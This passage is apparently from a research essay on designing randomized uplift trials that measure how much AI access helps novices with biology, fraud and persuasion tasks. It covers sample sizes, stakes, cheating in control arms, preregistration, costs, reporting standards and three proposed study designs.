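Here n is the number of people per arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the control arm completed the core sequence. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, a trial would need:

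n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 317

That is about 634 people in all, four times as many as Active Site recruited. Detecting an interaction would take even more people. The effect of AI is a difference between two averages, each from half of the participants, whereas the interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of them. Its variance is therefore four times as large, so an interaction needs four times the sample of a main effect of equal size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes the same rule. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the required sample quadruples again, to sixteen times that of the main effect.

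| Effect to detect | Approximate total sample |
|---|---|
| AI raises success by 6.6 points | 634 |
| Real stakes change uplift by 6.6 points | 2,540 |
| Real stakes change uplift by 3.3 points | 10,100 |

Online persuasion studies have recruited samples this large, but no laboratory trial has come close. For short tasks, a paired design can reduce the number of people needed. Each person does one task in each of the four conditions, in random order, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out. If one person's results on different tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the study needs about an eighth as many people, or fewer than 1,300 instead of 10,100. The paired design works badly for skills that take weeks to learn, because people can't forget what AI taught them before they start the next task without it.

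### Paying for success without rewarding cheating

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends payments meant to make participants about as motivated as a persistent attacker, with an hourly wage that suits their skills and bonuses for reaching milestones. A large prize for full success costs less per participant when few people succeed. If 10% of participants finish, a $5,000 prize costs an average of $500 per participant. But the prize may not motivate people who think they have no chance of winning it, so the smaller bonuses matter too.

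Prizes also give control participants a reason to use AI secretly, which can make uplift appear to depend on stakes when it doesn't. Suppose that AI raises success from 10% to 20% whatever the pay. If 5% of an unpaid control arm cheat and get the full benefit, the arm's success rate is 10.5% and the measured uplift is 9.5 percentage points. If 30% cheat when offered a prize, the control rate is 13% and the measured uplift is 7 points. Stakes would appear to reduce uplift by 2.5 points, although they only increased cheating.

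Supervised work on locked devices is the best protection against cheating. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops they provided and on the laboratory's network, and kept the two arms in separate spaces. Four of the 76 people in the control arm later admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

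Dropping the cheaters from the main analysis would be a mistake, because the people left in the control arm might differ from those in the AI arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends first analyzing everyone in their assigned arm, and then estimating the effect on people who follow the rules. In the example, AI use differs between the arms by 70 percentage points, and dividing the 7-point uplift by 0.7 recovers the true 10 points. The correction assumes that cheaters benefit as much from AI as people who use it openly.

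The same guidelines call for records of effort, such as active time, questions to the AI system and revisions. These records are especially useful in a factorial study, because if a prize doesn't make people in either arm work harder or differently, finding no interaction shows only that the prize was too weak.

### Matched laboratory and field studies

For some harmless tasks, researchers can measure uplift under both artificial and real conditions. They might randomly give AI access to some volunteers writing fundraising letters for an imaginary charity and to some staff writing letters for a real one. Dividing field uplift by laboratory uplift shows how much the effect shrinks or grows under real conditions. With enough pairs of studies, researchers can use the typical ratio to adjust the result of a study that has no field version.

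Suppose ten pairs have an average ratio of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a new laboratory study finds an uplift of 20 points. The best prediction for the field is 12 points, but if the ratios follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction range runs from about 0 to 24. Adding participants to each study would hardly narrow this range if the ratio really varies that much from task to task. Even so wide a range is useful because it shows how little can be concluded from the laboratory result alone.

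The field half doesn't always need a new trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees points out that companies often release products in stages and could work with academics to compare users who get access early with similar users who have to wait. This is cheap and avoids recruiting volunteers, but it works only if the order of access depends on something unrelated to skill or motivation, such as server capacity.

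The larger weakness of this approach is that it extrapolates from harmless tasks to harmful ones. Charity staff have real goals and deadlines, but they don't have to hide what they are doing. A set of harmless pairs can therefore estimate how results change outside the laboratory, but not how they change when people are committing a crime.

### Putting participants' own money at risk

In fraud and persuasion studies, researchers can give the targets something to lose. They could pay people for an earlier task, leave the money in a study account for a few weeks, and then let a simulated fraudster try to get it. Money that people have earned and held should feel more like their own than a bonus they receive minutes before the decision. Randomly varying the balance, for example between $10 and $100, would show whether people become more careful when they have more to lose, and whether that extra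 care protects them equally well against AI and human persuaders.

Unlike in several of the persuasion experiments, participants should be free to check claims online, ask a relative or take a day to decide.

Ethical limits matter most here, and a defensible version would have at least the following safeguards:

- Consent forms tell people that they may receive misleading messages during the study and could lose money from the study account, but nothing else.
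- The account is the only money at risk, and the researchers restore any losses afterward.
- The researchers exclude people in financial trouble or with impaired judgment, and stop if someone becomes distressed.
- Everyone learns the truth promptly in a private debriefing and can withdraw their data.

Some of these safeguards weaken the experiment. A warning about misleading messages puts people on guard, so researchers should wait several weeks before sending the first one. Promising participants their money back removes the stakes. Hiding the refund from them is deception, and it will work less well once people have heard about earlier studies. Even in a carefully designed study, losing $100 from a study account is a much smaller loss than losing a pension.

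The money itself is a modest expense. An average balance of $55 for 600 participants comes to $33,000, whether or not anyone falls for the fraud.

### Testing every step and checking the proxies

A trial that counts only complete success wastes most of its information when few people succeed. To detect a 1.3-fold increase in an outcome that 6.6% of the control arm achieve, researchers would need about 2,800 people per arm. They would need only about 170 per arm to detect the same relative increase in a step that half of the control arm complete.

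Such a comparison is fair only if participants can attempt each step even after failing earlier ones. In the Active Site trial, participants couldn't try to produce a virus until they had succeeded at growing cells, so only a selected group reached the later task. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning some participants to start at later steps, with correct materials from the earlier ones. Others should still attempt the whole sequence. If three steps have success rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and success at each is independent of the others, 12% of people will complete all three. If 20% do, the same people tend to succeed at every step, and multiplying the separate rates would understate the danger.

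Written plans need a different check. Researchers could match AI-assisted and unaided protocols for harmless laboratory procedures by grade, then have technicians who don't know which are which carry them out. If 30% of the AI-assisted protocols work and 50% of the equally graded unaided ones do, about 90 protocols from each arm would be enough to detect the gap. Having some authors carry out their own protocols would also show how well they understood what they wrote.

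Vaccaro and colleagues want to turn this kind of check into a general method. They would score tasks on features such as the expertise and time required, calculate how similar two tasks are, and trust a proxy only for tasks similar to those it has predicted well. In their main text, a proxy must explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. In the appendix, it needs only a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. With the numbers they use to illustrate the method, a proxy with no similarity to its target would also have a 68% chance of passing. They present these details as provisional, and the basic idea is sound. But validating the proxy requires measuring uplift on the target task, so no one can complete the check for a real weapon.

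### Skilled and practiced users

An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial can cover this possibility by recruiting people with different amounts of AI experience and assigning them to arms separately within each level. Zhang and colleagues counted all their participants as biology novices, but some had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts. Reporting their results separately would give a better idea of what a patient attacker could achieve.

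Training should come before random assignment, as it did in the Active Site trial. If only the AI arm receives it, participants might learn some biology from the training, and researchers would wrongly attribute that effect to the AI system. A four-hour course is also much shorter than the practice a committed attacker could get. Several weeks of practice on unrelated scientific problems would be more realistic, although it would cost more in wages and give participants more time to drop out.

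Differences in uplift between skill levels are interactions too, so detecting them requires samples as large as those for the stakes interaction. Researchers who can't recruit that many participants should estimate uplift for one clearly defined group, and should not treat a nonsignificant difference between small subgroups as evidence that skill doesn't matter.

### Thresholds and upper bounds

Preregistration stops a developer from deciding what counts as alarming after it has seen the results. Before collecting data, researchers make a dated record of their outcome measures, planned analysis and decision rule.

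The rule should reflect whether a false alarm or a missed effect is worse, and the advice on this conflicts. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes, because early mistakes could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They recommend 95% power at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, and warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real risks. The table shows how many people each choice would require to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

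| False-alarm rate | Power | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 317 |
| 5% | 95% | 526 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 539 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 802 |

For a decision about safeguards, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, since a company can remove an unnecessary safeguard but can't undo an attack. Gupta and colleagues' rule for Amazon's model instead made a real effect easier to miss, because it applied a strict correction for multiple outcomes and required a gain in both new and revised plans. If each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the study would detect both effects only 64% of the time.

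The smallest effect worth detecting influences the required sample size even more than the error rates do. Detecting a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, would take only 53 people per arm with a baseline of 6.6%, even at 95% power. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect an increase of that size but far too small to detect a doubling.

Studies that find no significant effect should report the largest effect their data allow. Active Site's upper limit, a risk ratio of 2.62, is good evidence against a fivefold increase but not against a doubling. Readers couldn't learn this from "no significant effect" alone. Supporting a claim of safety can also require more participants than supporting a claim of danger. If AI made no difference, a trial would need about 460 people per arm to have an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes a doubling.

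Upper bounds are just as useful when nobody succeeds. With no successes among 77 people, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 3.8%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 people with no successes.

### Fixed models and full reports

The AI system must also stay the same, or the researchers won't know what they measured. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found that a model with an unchanged name began refusing more requests while the team was designing a cybersecurity study. Active Site deliberately gave its AI arm new models as they came out, including GPT-5 after about six weeks. That was realistic, since an attacker would switch too, but it means the trial measured access to a changing set of models. Researchers who need a result for one model should get the developer's written guarantee that it won't change, or use downloadable weights, which nobody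 can alter remotely.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, in six categories from the relevance of the threat to the interpretation of results. A report gets a point, half a point or nothing on each. The scored criteria apply to question sets, but many would also work for uplift studies. Developers have to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, and how long their staff had to consider the results before release. When people provide the baseline, full credit also requires explaining how the researchers motivated them.

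Uplift studies should report the most that a participant could gain or lose, exactly what the payment was for, whether participants believed the stakes were real, and how much effort participants in each arm made. None of this information would help an attacker. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a model sentence for results that names the population, AI access, effect, comparison and study period, and ends by stating where the finding might not apply. Adding the stakes to that sentence would make it harder to present a result from paid volunteers as a finding about terrorists.

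### What a trial costs

METR's post on the Active Site trial gives the best public account of what an uplift study costs. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. For comparison, the post lists costs of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology questions. It argues that skilled staff, especially people who can organize the work, are scarcer than money.

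The total comes to about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. At that rate, a trial with the 634 people needed to detect a doubling would cost $7.9 million, and a factorial trial with 10,100 people would cost about $125 million. The real figures would be lower because most of the costs are fixed, but the factorial trial would still be unrealistic. Researchers should look for small interactions with stakes in cheap online tasks, and only for large ones in the laboratory.

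Testing several models in one trial also saves money, because they can share a control arm. Four separate trials with 317 people per arm would need about 2,540 people. A single trial could compare each of the four models with the control about as precisely with 1,430 people, if the control arm were twice the size of each AI arm.

### Objections

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial, so such studies may be out of date by the time they are published. METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. It also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as models appear. Such a trial would need to keep recruiting a control arm too, because search engines and people's skills also change.

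Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and predict the uplift from a new model from its scores on standard tests, running a human trial only when the prediction crosses a threshold. Making such predictions will require many more trials. Four of the nine public evaluations in their review give no uplift ratio. Waiting for the next trial also makes sense only if a company can still strengthen its safeguards, as the METR post acknowledges. A company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it should run the trial before publication.

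A second objection is that good reporting would help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, accepts that evaluators may need to withhold safety-critical data, findings from adversarial testing that could help malicious users, and test questions that might leak into training data. Independent experts can still review studies confidentially, though. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a confidential register and have independent experts review each design before data collection. *STREAM* lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body and publishes a statement from that body.

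Higher stakes raise ethical problems even when nobody deceives the participants. A prize worth several months' income could pressure someone short of money to stay in a study they want to leave. Active Site told participants they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked, and a trial with large prizes should also pay for milestones already reached. An ethics board approved Active Site's protocol, and a separate panel of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and had to authorize publication. Researchers can reward people for completing a harmless task, but even with a board's approval they shouldn't give anyone a reason to want real harm to happen or expose anyone to a real risk of arrest.

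The strongest objection to making uplift studies more realistic is that safety testers should find out the most that anyone could do with a model, rather than what an average volunteer does for a bonus. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A test of maximum capability is also faster and cheaper than a trial, and if even experts with an unrestricted model fail at a task, there is little reason to recruit 600 novices to attempt it.

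When a model does well on a test of maximum capability, the test can't show whether it would give people uplift in practice, because the test has no control arm and doesn't show how many people could reach that maximum. It makes sense to test maximum capability first, and to run a realistic trial when the result is too high to dismiss.

### Three specifications

The three studies below apply these ideas with sample sizes that researchers could plausibly recruit. Each calculation uses 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.

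| | Persuasion | Fraud | Laboratory skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | Professional human persuaders | Trained human operators | Internet without AI |
| Low and high stakes | £2 or £40 of earned money | $10 or $100 in a study account | Wage only, or wage plus prizes |
| Main outcome | Share of money donated | Share of people who transfer money | Furthest step reached |
| Participants | 6,150 | 1,570 | 640 |
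| Smallest detectable stakes interaction | 5 points | 10 points | 0.44 standard deviations |

In the persuasion study, British adults earn money in one session and return a week later to discuss a real campaign that they don't already support. Half talk with a fixed version of an AI system and half with a professional. Neither the AI system nor the professional is told to match the other's writing speed or length. Participants may leave at any time, look things up and wait a day before choosing how much to donate. If the share donated has a standard deviation of 35 points, each of the four groups needs about 1,540 people. Participants' earnings would cost about £129,000 and the professionals about £108,000, assuming 15-minute conversations at £140 an hour. A second donation offer a month later would test whether the effect lasts. The study would still provide little evidence about people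 who never agree to talk with a persuader.

The fraud study begins with ordinary surveys and a paid task. Several weeks later, either an AI system or a human operator contacts each participant with a harmless simulated scam. Researchers record replies, signs of trust, attempted and completed transfers, and operators' hours so they can calculate losses per target and per dollar spent. A random half of the accounts delay each payment and ask the owner to confirm it, as a bank might. The sample is large enough to detect an interaction of 10 percentage points if about 10% of people transfer money to the human operators and 20% to the AI system. The accounts hold about $86,000 in total, and all the safeguards for studies with real losses apply. Because participants have consented to possible deception, the success rates will probably understate how many people would fall for a real scam and should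 not be used as forecasts.

For the laboratory study, researchers recruit 640 novices, spend several weeks training them all to use AI, and assign them to the four groups. The study uses one fixed model, locked devices and a sequence of harmless tasks, with a few participants starting at later steps. Half of each group can earn bonuses for reaching milestones and $5,000 for completing the sequence. If 10% of those 320 people finish, the $5,000 prizes cost $160,000 in total. In a smaller companion study, trained biologists each work on several problems, half of them with AI.

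The preregistered threshold for the laboratory study is a doubling of the rate at which people complete the whole sequence. If the upper end of the 95% interval is below 2, the developer can report that the trial found good evidence against a doubling among novices with these stakes. Otherwise, the developer keeps the stronger safeguards until it has better evidence. At Active Site's baseline of 6.6%, a model that gave no uplift would pass this test only about 64% of the time, so a developer that wanted to improve those odds would have to pay for a larger trial.
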